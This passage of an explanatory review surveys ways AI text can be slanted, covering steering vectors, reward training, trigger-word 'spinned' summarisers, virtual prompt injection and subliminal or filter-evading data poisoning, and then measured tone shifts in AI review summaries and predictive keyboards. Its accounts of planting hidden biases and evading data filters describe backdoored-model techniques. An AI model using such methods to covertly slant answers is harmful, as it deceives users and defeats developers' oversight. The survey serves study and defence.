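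Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, point out another weakness of ordinary steering vectors, which is that they push every token equally, whereas a prompt changes the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others. They trained small models to imitate this uneven pattern, and these compared favourably with prompting on AxBench and on adopting personas. Prompting's advantage over steering may therefore not last.

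### Steered summaries and invented facts

Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, tested steering on summaries, which are much closer to the hotel case. They used 13 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters and built their sentiment vector from 100 pairs of texts. The scores below are averages for news summaries by the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, and a score of 0 is neutral.

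| Method | Average sentiment |
|---|---|
| Vector, strength −2 | −0.55 |
| Vector, strength −1 | −0.30 |
| Instruction discouraging positive sentiment | −0.30 |
| Neutral instruction | −0.08 |
| Instruction encouraging positive sentiment | 0.27 |
| Vector, strength 1 | 0.20 |
| Vector, strength 2 | 0.79 |

At a strength of 1, the steering vector shifted sentiment roughly as much as an instruction did, and at 2 it shifted it much more. In larger models, the two methods were about equally strong. Combining them worked best. With a matching instruction, a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model reached a sentiment of about 0.5 in either direction with the vector at a third of the strength it needed alone.

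Above a strength of 2, the summaries deteriorated. The models first invented facts to suit the tone, adding good news that wasn't in the article or, with negative steering, unpleasant details. Strong positive steering of a hotel summary, for example, might add a pool that the hotel doesn't have. At still higher strengths, the models repeated the same few words. Sentiment steering caused more invention than steering for simpler language did. These invented facts fit poorly with the idea that style is a filter over unchanged facts, which Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026) offer as an intuition in *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*.

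Milder steering seems safer. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, quality scores held steady at strengths between −1.5 and 1.5. But the scoring software measured fluency and similarity to a reference summary, and Braun and colleagues acknowledge that it can miss subtle fabrications. It could also miss a summary that omitted only the bar downstairs. Panickssery and colleagues found no significant loss on a general-knowledge exam covering 57 subjects. This shows that the models retained their knowledge, but the exam didn't test whether they would report facts evenly.

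### Who can do it, and what a user would see

Activation steering requires access to the model's internals. Anyone who runs a model with downloadable weights has that access, and so does the provider of a closed model. Panickssery and colleagues needed less than five minutes on one graphics processor to make a vector. A company that rents a closed model usually can't use the method, because commercial interfaces generally don't expose activations, as Turner and colleagues point out. Neither can the owner of the noisy hotel, who can only plant a review.

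Users don't see the steering vector, and publishing the system prompt would not reveal it, just as it would not reveal reweighted logits. Turner and colleagues compare the vector to a "bias term", a constant that many networks already add at each layer. Someone could in principle store the vector in a modified copy of an open model and release it, so that people who downloaded the copy got slanted text without running any extra software. They could find the change by comparing the copy's weights with the original's.

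Heavy steering is easy to notice in the text. With a sadness vector at a strength of 0.6, Guardieiro and colleagues got a repetitive definition of art that included "a sense of loss that is a sense of grief", although at 0.4 the answer was fluent and on topic. To study how people perceive gentler steering, Diallo and colleagues steered a Llama 3 model towards six emotions at eight strengths and collected more than 7,000 ratings from 190 people. A strength of about 0.15 reliably made the intended emotion more noticeable and left the text easy to understand. The effect was largest for disgust and fear and close to zero for surprise.

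So people can perceive moderate steering, at least when a researcher asks them to rate the emotion in a text. These raters had also passed a screening test for recognising emotions. A traveller skimming a hotel summary hasn't been asked to look for emotion, and travel sites normally sound cheerful.

The provider is much better placed to notice slanted answers. In AxBench, the difference-of-averages vector was poor at steering but among the best methods for detecting whether a text contained a concept, slightly ahead of asking a language model to judge. A provider could measure its chatbot's activations along a sentiment direction and flag unusually positive answers about particular companies. An outside auditor would need access to the activations to do the same.

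## Steering through training and planted training data

Training can build a slant into a model's weights, so the model needs no hidden prompt or steering vector while it runs. Developers often train models to use a certain tone, usually for harmless reasons such as making a chatbot polite, but the same method could make a model describe particular hotels too favorably. An outsider can have a similar effect by planting slanted examples in a developer's training data.

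### Rewarding a tone

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 to write cheerfully. The model wrote four short continuations for each of many book passages, and paid labellers picked the "most positive and happy" one. The researchers used 5,000 of these choices to train a second network, called a reward model, to predict how much labellers would like a given continuation. They then trained GPT-2 by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes text, the reward model scores it, and the training process adjusts GPT-2's weights to make high-scoring text more likely.

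A model trained on the score alone ends up writing incoherent text that happens to score well. Ziegler and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for straying from the original model:

objective = average reward − β × KL(π, ρ)

Here ρ is the original model and π is the one in training. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π's probability ÷ ρ's probability) over the texts that π writes. It is 0 when the two models give every text the same probability, and β sets how much each unit of divergence costs. The model that maximises this objective is:

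π*(text) ∝ ρ(text) × exp(r(text) / β)

Suppose the original model is equally likely to write "The terrace is lovely" and "The terrace is windy", and the rewards are 1 and 0. With β at 1, training multiplies the first probability by exp(1), or 2.72, and the second by exp(0), or 1. The first reply then has a probability of 2.72 ÷ 3.72, or 73 per cent. With β at 0.2, the first factor is exp(5), or about 148, and the first reply appears over 99 per cent of the time.

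Because of the penalty, training with β at 1 stops at 73 per cent. A model that always wrote "lovely" would get the full reward of 1 minus a penalty of 0.69, for a score of 0.31. The unchanged model scores 0.5, and the model that writes "lovely" 73 per cent of the time scores 0.62.

Like DExperts, the formula multiplies the original model's probabilities, with 1/β in place of α. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) interprets the formula as Bayesian inference, with the original model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. Without the penalty, the model could end up repeating a few top-scoring texts.

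Ziegler and colleagues adjusted β during training to aim for a divergence of 10. If that is spread evenly over the 24 tokens of a continuation, each token is typically only about 1.5 times as probable as before. Labellers still preferred the trained model's text to the original's for 88 per cent of passages, and training on 20,000 choices instead of 5,000 made no clear difference. In one passage, three people walk up to the counter of a police station. The paper prints three of the trained model's continuations, and the officer smiles in all of them. A reader who saw only one would have no reason to suspect that the text was slanted.

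The team also accidentally trained a model to write sexually explicit text. A change to the code reversed the sign of the reward, which would normally have produced gibberish, but the same bug altered the penalty in a way that kept the text fluent. The instructions had told labellers to rate sexually explicit text as strongly negative, so the model soon wrote only that, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep during training and noticed only when it had finished. A milder mistake, such as instructions that led labellers to favour reassuring answers, could easily have gone unnoticed for longer.

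### A slant tied to one subject

Because the model behaves normally on other subjects, a slant that applies to only one name is harder to find than cheerfulness about everything, which is easy to spot after a few questions.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2021), in *Spinning Language Models*, built summarisers with this kind of slant and called them "spinned". They trained BART, a small model, to write summaries of BBC news articles that matched human-written ones. Whenever an article contained a chosen trigger word, a sentiment classifier also had to rate the summary as positive. These two goals rarely conflict, since an article can usually be summarised accurately in several ways.

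With "Bolshevik" as the trigger, the classifier rated 65.3 per cent of the summaries positive, compared with 41.2 per cent for an ordinary model. When the word was absent, the share was 40.3 per cent. The trigger "Mercedes" raised the share to 70.1 per cent, while "David Attenborough" raised it to only 49.6 per cent. Some articles were too grim for any coherent summary to be positive.

Slanting the summaries barely lowered their scores on ROUGE-1, the usual quality check, which measures how many words a summary shares with a human-written one. With the "Bolshevik" trigger, the score fell from 41.7 to 40.2. The slanted summary of an article about Livingston, a Scottish town with a mining past, reported "a strong sense of optimism about the future" and scored higher than the ordinary one, at 37.3 against 32.1.

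Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov controlled the training, whereas Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, assumed an attacker who can only contribute some of the data. Developers teach a model to follow instructions by training it on thousands of requests paired with good answers. The researchers replaced a few of these pairs with ordinary questions about one topic, paired with slanted answers. The trained model then behaved as if each user who raised the topic had added an instruction such as "Describe Joe Biden negatively", although no such instruction appeared in the data or the prompt. The researchers call this virtual prompt injection.

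The model was Alpaca, with 7 billion parameters and 52,000 training pairs. The table gives the share of answers with the intended sentiment when 520 of those pairs (1 per cent) were slanted. The middle column gives the share for an Alpaca trained without slanted pairs when its prompt openly asked for the slant.

| Topic and intended sentiment | Untampered | Openly instructed | Trained on planted data |
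|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden, negative | 0% | 11% | 44.5% |
| OpenAI, negative | 6% | 21% | 72% |
| Abortion, negative | 10% | 25.5% | 32% |
| Joe Biden, positive | 82.5% | 90.5% | 93% |
| OpenAI, positive | 82% | 93% | 97% |
| Abortion, positive | 35.5% | 61.5% | 73% |

Much smaller amounts of slanted data also worked. With 52 slanted pairs, 0.1 per cent of the data, negative answers about Biden rose from 0 to 40 per cent, and with 26 pairs they rose to 26 per cent. Going above 1 per cent did not increase the effect, probably because some questions, such as which president Biden served under, can't be given a slanted answer. Yan and colleagues suspect that it was easier to make the model disparage OpenAI than abortion because the original training text contained far less about OpenAI.

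Planted data beat the open instruction in every row, but Alpaca follows instructions poorly by current standards. The stronger model that wrote the slanted answers reached 44 per cent on Biden when instructed openly, about the same as Alpaca with planted data.

The slant lowered the quality of answers about Biden, which GPT-4, acting as judge, rated 5.3 out of 10, down from 7.3. Its ratings on general requests hardly changed. Yan and colleagues read some of the answers and thought that people would struggle to identify the bias without consulting other sources, but they didn't test this on readers.

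They also point out that a developer might use the method on its own model, because hidden prompts can leak.

### Preferences passed on through unrelated data

Someone who searched Alpaca's training data for "Biden" could have found the slanted answers. In more recent experiments, models acquire a preference for something from training data that never mentions it.

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, use the term subliminal learning for when a model picks up a trait from another model's output, even though the output seems unrelated to the trait. They told one copy of GPT-4.1 nano, the teacher, that it loved owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. They kept only answers in the right format, made up of digits, spaces and basic punctuation, and trained a fresh copy, the student, on 10,000 of them. The student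 named the owl as its favourite animal 12 per cent of the time before training and more than 60 per cent afterwards. Numbers from a teacher without the instruction had no comparable effect. The teacher's preference passed to the student for all five animals and five trees in the main test, and also when the teacher wrote computer code instead of numbers.

Part of the explanation is that teacher and student start with the same weights. Cloud and colleagues prove that if training moves the teacher's weights slightly, a student that takes a small step towards imitating the teacher's output, on any subject, can't move in the opposite direction. The core of the argument is short if the student minimises squared error. Let d be the teacher's change in weights, and let J be the table of how much each output changes per unit change in each weight. The teacher's outputs then change by Jd. The student's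 step to close that gap is ηJᵀJd, where η is a small positive number and Jᵀ is the table J with its rows and columns swapped. How far this step goes in the teacher's direction depends on:

d · (ηJᵀJd) = η|Jd|²

A square can't be negative, and this one is zero only if the teacher's change left its outputs on those prompts unaffected. So in general, imitating the numbers moves the student at least slightly towards preferring owls. The theorem covers a single small step, so it doesn't predict how large the effect will be after thousands of steps. It also applies to teachers changed by training. The main experiment used a prompt instead, but Cloud and colleagues got similar results with trained teachers.

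The effect mostly did not occur between different models, as the theorem would suggest. The exception was GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly started from the same weights.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, doubt that the effect is robust. LoRA reduces the computation needed for training by learning a small add-on instead of changing the model's existing weights. A setting called the rank determines the add-on's size. In the open models they tested, the effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also usually faded if the system prompt changed after training. One Qwen student named the wolf 50.4 per cent of the time with the system prompt used in training, but 12.9 per cent with no system prompt, compared with 8.9 per cent for an untrained model that also had none. These results make accidental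 transmission look less likely in open models. Its likelihood in OpenAI's models, where the effect is most consistent, remains uncertain because Cloud and colleagues trained those through OpenAI's commercial service, which doesn't disclose its method.

Ordinary prose can also carry a preference. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) describes student models trained on a teacher model's faithful paraphrases. The students' preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the texts were unrelated to that preference, and by 18.1 points when the texts contradicted it.

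A model naming an animal more often is weak evidence of sentiment toward that animal. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), which tests whether training on numbers can affect generated images, notes that a student model may become sensitive to the topic of owls without acquiring a preference for them. A chatbot that was similarly sensitive to a hotel would mention it more often but might not praise it.

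### What filters caught

Filtering the training data worked fairly well against virtual prompt injection. Yan and colleagues had ChatGPT rate the quality of every training pair and discarded those with low scores, which removed most of the planted pairs in most settings. Negative answers about Biden and OpenAI fell to about the level of an untampered model, but the filter worked less well on abortion and on praise for Biden. Telling the trained model to avoid bias had almost no effect on Alpaca. With GPT-3.5, it cut negative answers about Biden from 29 to 12 per cent, still far above the 0.5 per cent from an untampered model.

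Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, designed their planted data to survive such filters. They instructed a Gemma model to favour a target, such as the United Kingdom, and collected its very short answers to 52,000 everyday requests. They then removed every answer that matched a list of British references or that another model judged to be at all pro-British. The remaining answers looked like training data for a terse chatbot. The researchers trained models from several companies on this data, then asked each model to name its favourite country, wording the request 50 different ways. For other targets, they asked for its favourite president or religion.

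The researchers also gave the defenders unrealistic advantages. One filter was a model that was given the target and an exact description of how the attack worked. Another defence used a different model to paraphrase every answer. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 named the target after training on the remaining data. Models trained on clean data almost never named it.

| Target | 10% of data removed at random | Informed filter | All answers paraphrased |
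|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| Ronald Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |

Each figure is based on about 50 questions, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. None of the filters that Draganov and colleagues tested in detail flagged more than 6 per cent of the planted answers, about the same rate as in clean data. However, one filter, an informed model judge, caught every planted example in several older attacks.

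Paraphrasing cut the Stalin figure by three-quarters and, on the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, cut the Reagan figure from 78 to 24 per cent. Draganov and colleagues call the reductions from the strongest defences marginal, which understates these results. Some of the signal may therefore lie in word choice. For instance, paraphrasing changed "bin liners" to "trash bags" in a party checklist that the informed filter removed. Draganov and colleagues suggest that models from different companies learn similar associations between subtle wording and particular subjects. That would explain why the preference transfers between those models when the effect of Cloud's number sequences mostly doesn't. They haven't identified which features matter. Oddly, openly slanted training data that they produced with a steering vector transferred the preference less well.

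Other work also gives little reason to rely on filters. Data attribution tries to trace a model's behaviour back to the training examples responsible, but *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) concludes that it can't do so reliably. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) instead tries to predict how data will affect a model's behaviour before the model is trained on it, and one of its tests uses hidden pro-Reagan data.

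Examining the trained model can work better. When Draganov and colleagues asked their models direct questions, such as what their favourite thing was, a judge flagged a problem in every evaluation of the simple attack, but also in 30 per cent of evaluations of a clean model. Direct questions worked much less well on models that favoured Catholicism only when the user mentioned Reagan, because an auditor would have to guess the trigger. The same problem limits Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's defence, which swaps names into test articles and looks for unusual changes in the summaries. It correctly picked out "Twitter" from a list of company names, but it can only find names on the list.

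*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) presents SALVE, a method that searches for a prompt describing what training has instilled in a model. The researchers tested it on models trained on existing examples selected to encourage sycophancy or harmful behaviour. For almost all the models, at least one of three searches found a prompt that exposed the trait. Another option is to audit a large sample of a model's ordinary outputs.

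### Who could do this, and to which models

A company that controls a model's training can reward a tone, and 5,000 judgements are cheap. A booking site that runs its own model could also apply the slant to hotels that pay commission. Planting data requires less control over training. Yan and colleagues suggest that an attacker could publish a useful dataset or work for a firm that supplies training examples, though they add that a developer's data isn't easy to reach. The owner of the noisy hotel would find it harder, because flattering web pages would be a tiny part of the vast amount of text on which developers first train a model. None of these experiments tested planted pages of that kind.

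Further training can remove much of a slant. When Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov retrained a slanted summariser on clean articles, only 44.8 per cent of its summaries with the trigger were positive, close to the ordinary model's 41.2 per cent. A company that downloads a slanted model and adapts it might remove most of the slant without knowing it was there.

Larger models are not clearly safer. Virtual prompt injection worked about as well on the 13-billion-parameter version of Alpaca as on the 7-billion-parameter version. Draganov and colleagues tried to instil a preference for each of 30 public figures in Gemma models of 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, and succeeded with more of the figures as model size increased.

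The share of planted data is a bigger obstacle to applying these results to commercial chatbots. Draganov and colleagues used only planted answers in their main datasets, and found that success depended on the planted share, regardless of the total number of examples. Yan and colleagues needed to plant only one example in a thousand, but their planted examples openly criticised Biden. An attacker who wants to hide a slant from filters may therefore have to supply a much larger share of the training data.

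## Unrequested changes of tone in AI summaries

A summary can differ in tone from its source even when nobody has steered the model, because shortening a text means choosing what to drop. Shopping and travel sites usually show AI summaries above the reviews, so many people read the summary first and some read nothing else. Researchers have measured how often the tone changes, in which direction, and whether shoppers' choices change with it.

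### How often the sentiment changes

Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, had language models summarise 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 interviews from the broadcasters NPR and CNN. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then labelled every source and every summary positive, neutral or negative. The measure is the share of summaries whose label differs from that of their source:

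φ = (1/n) × Σ I(source label ≠ summary label)

Here n is the number of summaries, and I is 1 when the two labels differ and 0 when they match. The table gives the results. It also splits the changes in Amazon summaries by direction for the four models with that breakdown.

| Model | Amazon, label changed | More positive | More negative | Interviews, label changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16.0% | 7.9% | 8.1% | 24.8% |
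| Llama 3.2 3B | 14.9% | 7.6% | 7.3% | 22.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.5% | 6.5% | 8.0% | 21.9% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 34.5% | 10.7% | 23.8% | 26.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 27.8% | – | – | 45.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 26.5% | – | – | 41.9% |

The average in the published paper is 26.42 per cent, up from 21.86 per cent in a July 2025 version. The increase comes entirely from Qwen and Gemma, which Alessa and colleagues added after a peer reviewer asked about them. These two are newer than the other four and changed the sentiment of interviews far more often, so newer models are not necessarily more faithful. All six are well behind today's best models.

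The most common change in the Amazon summaries was from positive to neutral. It affected 6 to 7 per cent of summaries by GPT-3.5 and the two Llama models, and 21 per cent of those by Phi-3 Mini. Nearly three-quarters of all the changes were to neutral, so a summary that changed the tone was usually blander than the original. Online reviews tend to be positive, so there may also have been more positive reviews to change. In the interviews, most changes were from neutral to negative or the reverse.

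Three of these four models made Amazon reviews more positive about as often as more negative, so they showed no clear slant. Only Phi-3 Mini had a clear slant, which was toward less positive summaries. ScienceBlog's *Chatbots Are Rewriting What You Think About the Products You Buy* reported that the models tend to lean positive, but these figures don't support that.

Some of the apparent changes may be labelling errors by GPT-4o-mini. When Alessa and colleagues tested it on 500 Amazon reviews, its labels matched the reviewers' star ratings 92 per cent of the time. If it mislabels 8 per cent of texts, and its mistakes on a review and on the summary are independent, about 15 per cent of summaries would show a changed label even if all of them were faithful. That is roughly the rate measured for GPT-3.5 and the Llama models. The mistakes probably aren't independent, since a summary repeats much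 of what made the review hard to classify, so labelling errors probably produce fewer false changes than this. They can't explain the 46 per cent measured for Qwen.

The sentiment label can also change when the summary is reasonable. In one example, a reviewer praises a Samsung tablet at length, then complains about storage and the battery and decides to return it. GPT-4o-mini labelled the review neutral and GPT-3.5's summary of it negative. But the summary includes the apps the reviewer liked, the faults and the decision to return the tablet, which seems fair for a review that contains the words "I am disappointed".

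The Amazon sample was also unusual. Alessa and colleagues told peer reviewers that they had picked the 1,000 longest reviews that fitted their limits, averaging about 2,200 tokens. Reviews that long usually have room for both praise and complaint, and a three-line review might keep its tone more easily when summarised. One peer reviewer objected that the study had no human summaries for comparison. The researchers agreed that they couldn't tell whether people would do better, but replied that human summarisers aren't a realistic alternative at this scale.

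One likely cause of changed tone is that models give too much weight to the start of a text. Alessa and colleagues split each source into thirds and used another program to score how similar the summary was to each third. Averaged over all six models, 10 per cent of summaries were more similar to the opening than to the middle by more than a set margin. If a hotel guest praises the terrace first and complains about the bar downstairs later, a summary could therefore make them seem happier than they were.

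Telling the models to summarise without bias and preserve the original sentiment did not reliably help. On Amazon reviews, these instructions cut Phi-3 Mini's rate of changed labels from 34.5 to 25.5 per cent, but raised that of Llama 3.2 3B from 14.9 to 24.0 per cent. For Llama 3 8B, the best of 18 methods multiplied the probability of negative words by 0.3 as the model wrote, a cruder form of the reweighting in DExperts. This lowered the rate from 14.5 to 13.6 per cent, a difference of nine reviews in a thousand. Making negative words less likely may also weaken complaints that the summary should preserve.

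### A test of what people would buy

To test whether changed tone affects buying decisions, Alessa and colleagues had 70 people read either original reviews of products such as headlamps and radios or AI summaries of those reviews. Participants chose the product 83.7 per cent of the time after reading a summary and 52.3 per cent after reading an original review, according to Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something*. They were also willing to pay 4.5 per cent more after reading a summary.

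These figures round to 84 and 52 per cent, a difference of 32 percentage points. The paper's abstract describes people as "32% more likely" to buy, but that phrase normally means a relative increase, which would raise 52 per cent to only about 69. The actual relative increase is about 60 per cent.

The 32-point increase in purchases is the effect of summaries that greatly changed a review's tone, not the average effect of reading an AI summary. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, the university's own account, states that the researchers chose examples with "extreme framing changes". In their reply to the peer reviewers, Alessa and colleagues say that every summary in the test had turned a neutral or negative review positive. In the Amazon data, such summaries made up just under 4 per cent of the output of each of the four models for which there is a breakdown. If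 they raised purchases by 32 points and all other summaries had no effect, the average over all summaries would be a little over one point. The more common shift, from positive to neutral, might well reduce purchases.

According to ScienceBlog, participants chose between two makers of the same product, such as an electric kettle or a video doorbell. With two options, 50 per cent is an even split, so the original reviews gave neither maker much of an advantage. If so, the test would show that a rosier summary can persuade people to choose one maker over another, but not that it would lead them to buy more kettles. Participants also didn't spend any money. The summaries were presumably much shorter than the reviews, so brevity may also have contributed to the effect.

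The researchers report a chi-squared statistic of 78, which measures how far the two percentages are from what chance would produce. In a comparison like this one, the statistic can't exceed the number of answers, so the 70 participants must have given more than one each on average. Answers from the same person tend to be similar, and a plain chi-squared test ignores this. The evidence is therefore weaker than the reported p-value (below 0.001) suggests, though an effect this large probably isn't due to chance.

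Choices and prices show whether summaries influenced participants, but not whether participants suspected that a summary had made the review sound more positive. They had little chance to find out if they saw only the summary. A shopper would have to read the reviews to check the tone, whereas someone who asks a model to rewrite their own opinion already knows what they meant to say.

### Hotel summaries and a flawed yardstick

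The UC San Diego team summarised one review at a time in a laboratory. Quan and Shen (2026), in *Soft Deception by Design*, studied summaries that travellers see on TripAdvisor. They collected the site's AI summaries for 905 hotels in 21 American cities, along with 96,630 guest reviews written over the preceding year. On a scale from −1 to 1, the summaries had an average sentiment of 0.94 and the reviews 0.71.

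The gap of 0.23 was widest for hotels rated around two and a half to three stars, at up to 0.45, and narrowed towards zero at five stars. It was also wider for hotels with few reviews. Quan and Shen suggest that training for helpfulness and safety makes models default to positive language when the reviews provide little information. If so, travellers would get overly positive summaries of the hotels they most need to be warned about.

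Their effect size of d = 1.30 isn't comparable to the 0.5 for the opinionated writing assistant. They appear to have divided the average gap by how much the gap varied from hotel to hotel, not by how much individual people or texts varied.

There is a more serious problem with the scores themselves. They come from VADER, a program that Hutto and Gilbert published in 2014. VADER looks up each word in a list of ratings, such as a positive number for "lovely" and a negative one for "awful", adjusts for words like "not" and "very", and adds up the results to get a sum s. It then squeezes the sum into the range from −1 to 1:

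score = s ÷ √(s² + 15)

The score depends on the total, with no division by the length of the text. Suppose that each favourable word adds 2 and each unfavourable word subtracts 2:

| Text | s | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Short review with two favourable words | 4 | 0.72 |
| Summary with five favourable words | 10 | 0.93 |
| Summary with seven favourable and two unfavourable words | 10 | 0.93 |

The short review contains only praise, but it scores well below the summary that includes two complaints. The first two scores are also almost exactly the averages that Quan and Shen found for reviews and summaries. Their result could therefore occur if the summaries were longer than the reviews but no more positive.

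Averaging the review scores widens the gap further when some reviews are negative. Suppose that eight of a hotel's ten reviews have a sum of 6 and the other two have a sum of −6. They score 0.84 and −0.84, for an average of 0.50. A summary with the same balance, eight favourable words and two unfavourable ones, has a sum of 12 and scores 0.95, which is 0.45 higher. If all ten reviews had a sum of 6, their average would be 0.84 and a summary with ten favourable words would score 0.98, a gap of only 0.14. Even faithful summaries would therefore appear to flatter poorly rated hotels more, as Quan and Shen found.

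Quan and Shen used a hotel's rating, number of reviews, price tier and city to predict the gap. They list no control for length, and their other checks, such as repeating the analysis on the most recent six months, don't address the problem. They name their reliance on VADER as a limitation. In *Generative AI as a market intermediary*, a commentary given at the same conference, Holtz (2026) asks whether the result would hold with another measure of sentiment. He also objects to drawing a general claim about AI from one website and one summariser.

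The study can't show whether TripAdvisor's summaries are more positive than the guests' reviews, or by how much. The summaries may still soften the reviews somewhat, since the formula doesn't obviously explain why the gap was wider for hotels with few reviews. One way to check would be to score each summary alongside an equally long text made of randomly chosen sentences from that hotel's reviews.

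### Fake reviews in Amazon's summaries

A summary can also be faithful to its sources but give too much weight to the wrong ones. *AI Summaries Overrepresent Fake Reviews* (Zhai and Ching, 2026), a preliminary draft, examines the system Amazon introduced in August 2023 to summarize reviews. One program extracts the keywords reviewers mention most often. A second step rates the sentiment of only the reviews that mention them, and a small language model turns the result into a paragraph.

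This favours reviews that repeat common themes, as fake reviews tend to do. Sellers recruit people through private social media groups and refund their purchases in exchange for five-star reviews. A reviewer with little experience of the product praises it in general terms. A real customer is more likely to mention a specific detail, such as a charging port that jams when the case is on.

Zhai and Ching counted a review as fake if it gave five stars, came from a reviewer whom earlier research had identified as fake, and concerned a seller known to buy reviews. These reviews mentioned 0.40 of Amazon's keywords on average, compared with 0.21 for genuine reviews and 0.26 for genuine five-star ones. This is partly because fake reviews are longer, at 58 words against 43 for genuine five-star reviews, and per word they mention keywords only about 17 per cent more often. The extra length still gives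 fake reviews more influence on the summary.

They then looked at nearly 17,000 products on Amazon. They couldn't tell which individual reviews were fake, so they used RateBud, a website that grades how credible a product's reviews are. Reviews averaged 0.75 keyword mentions for products graded C or lower and 0.40 for the others. The suspect products may differ in other ways, and attributing the difference to fake reviews assumes that genuine reviews mention keywords equally often for all products.

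Suspect products also received more positive summaries than other products with similar star ratings. After Amazon introduced the summaries, the sales ranks of suspect products improved by about 20 per cent on average, while those of products that Amazon sells itself worsened by about 10 per cent. The change in sales ranks is weaker evidence than the difference in keywords, because Amazon didn't introduce the summaries at random and sellers who buy reviews may also be promoting their products in other ways.

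The owner of the noisy hotel could exploit this kind of system without planting any instructions. Twenty paid reviews praising the "friendly staff" and "great location" would give the summariser two clear themes. The complaints about the bar might not form a theme if one guest mentioned bass, another shouting and a third not having slept. A traveller would struggle to detect this even by reading the reviews, because the summary would match most of them.

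### Positive-only summaries on a car site

*When AI Disclosure Backfires*, by Choi, Ghose and colleagues, provides the best evidence on how slanted summaries affect real purchases. Between November 2024 and August 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 152,634 users of an Asian car-sales platform, where the average price was about $62,000, to seven groups. One group saw no summary of a car's reviews. The other six saw either a balanced summary, with strengths and weaknesses, or one that gave only strengths, and the summary was either unlabeled or labeled "Human Editor-Generated" or "AI-Generated".

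The consultation rate in the table is the share of cases in which a user who viewed a car asked for an appointment with the dealer. Each group had about 22,000 users.

| Summary | Label | Consultation rate | Cars bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.49% | 60 |
| Balanced | None | 2.51% | 70 |
| Balanced | Human editor | 2.41% | 97 |
| Balanced | AI | 2.97% | 38 |
| Positive only | None | 2.70% | 85 |
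| Positive only | Human editor | 2.70% | 110 |
| Positive only | AI | 2.47% | 87 |

Without a label, leaving out the weaknesses raised the consultation rate by about 0.2 percentage points. Purchases rose from 70 to 85, but Choi and colleagues found no statistically significant difference. The effect in the UC San Diego test was much larger, at 32 points. Participants in that test made hypothetical choices about cheap products, and every summary had reversed or improved the tone of its source. Car buyers can inspect the car and talk to the dealer before they pay.

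The AI label had a larger effect, which depended on the slant. On balanced summaries, it raised the consultation rate from 2.51 to 2.97 per cent and cut purchases from 70 to 38. On positive-only summaries, it lowered consultations slightly and left purchases unchanged. Choi and colleagues think shoppers assume that an AI has read all the reviews, so they find both the strengths and the weaknesses more credible. The strengths would then lead them to consult the dealer, but the weaknesses would deter them from buying. The evidence for this explanation is indirect, as it comes from the pattern being stronger for cars with higher ratings and more reviews.

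Holtz warns that with so many groups, some differences will look significant by chance, and that the pattern might hold for only a couple of them. This concern is fair because the purchase counts are small. Still, among shoppers who saw the AI label, those with a positive-only summary bought 87 cars and those with a balanced one bought 38, a difference that is hard to attribute to chance. A platform that had to label its AI summaries would have a strong commercial reason to leave out weaknesses.

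Choi and colleagues recorded what shoppers did but not what they noticed. Shoppers who saw positive-only summaries without an AI label asked for slightly more appointments, but this doesn't show that they missed the slant. Noticing that a summary listed no drawbacks could have made shoppers lose interest, or it could have led them to book an appointment to ask the dealer about them.

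## How slanted suggestions change what people write

A reader sees a summary only once it is finished, but someone writing with predictive text sees slanted suggestions one phrase at a time and decides whether to accept each one. Suppose a guest reviewing the noisy hotel on a phone types "The staff" and the keyboard offers "were super friendly". The guest thinks this is fair, taps it and goes on to describe a helpful receptionist. The review is true and the guest has approved every word, but a different suggestion might have led the guest to write about the bar downstairs instead. To measure this effect, researchers compare texts that people wrote with different suggestions.

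### Restaurant reviews on a skewed keyboard

Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos (2018), in *Sentiment Bias in Predictive Text Recommendations Results in Biased Writing*, ran the first test of this kind. They asked 38 people to name four places where they had eaten, two better than average and two worse, and to review them on their own phones. The keyboard suggested three words at a time, each with a longer phrase previewed beneath it, and repeated taps entered the phrase word by word. The researchers skewed the phrases towards praise for two of each person's reviews and towards criticism for the other two, and collected 152 reviews in all.

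To skew the phrases, the software generated 400 candidates and started with the three most probable. It then swapped in more positive or more negative ones, provided each was at least 36 per cent as probable as the phrase it replaced. Without that limit, the suggestions were sometimes awkward or irrelevant, and people in early trials ignored them. In his doctoral dissertation, *Impacts of Predictive Text on Writing Content*, Arnold (2020) reports that several other pilot studies failed for the same reason. An operator who wants to slant people's writing therefore can't slant the suggestions very far, or people will soon ignore them.

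Raters scored every sentence from 0 to 2 for positive content and, separately, for negative content. Reviews averaged 1.22 for positive content when written with the positive skew and 0.98 with the negative skew. That gap, a d of roughly 0.4, is about three-quarters of the difference associated with one extra star in the writer's own rating. The amount of negative content did not differ significantly. With the positive skew, people apparently praised more warmly but kept their complaints. Arnold and colleagues suggest that sentences that would have been mildly positive became clearly positive.

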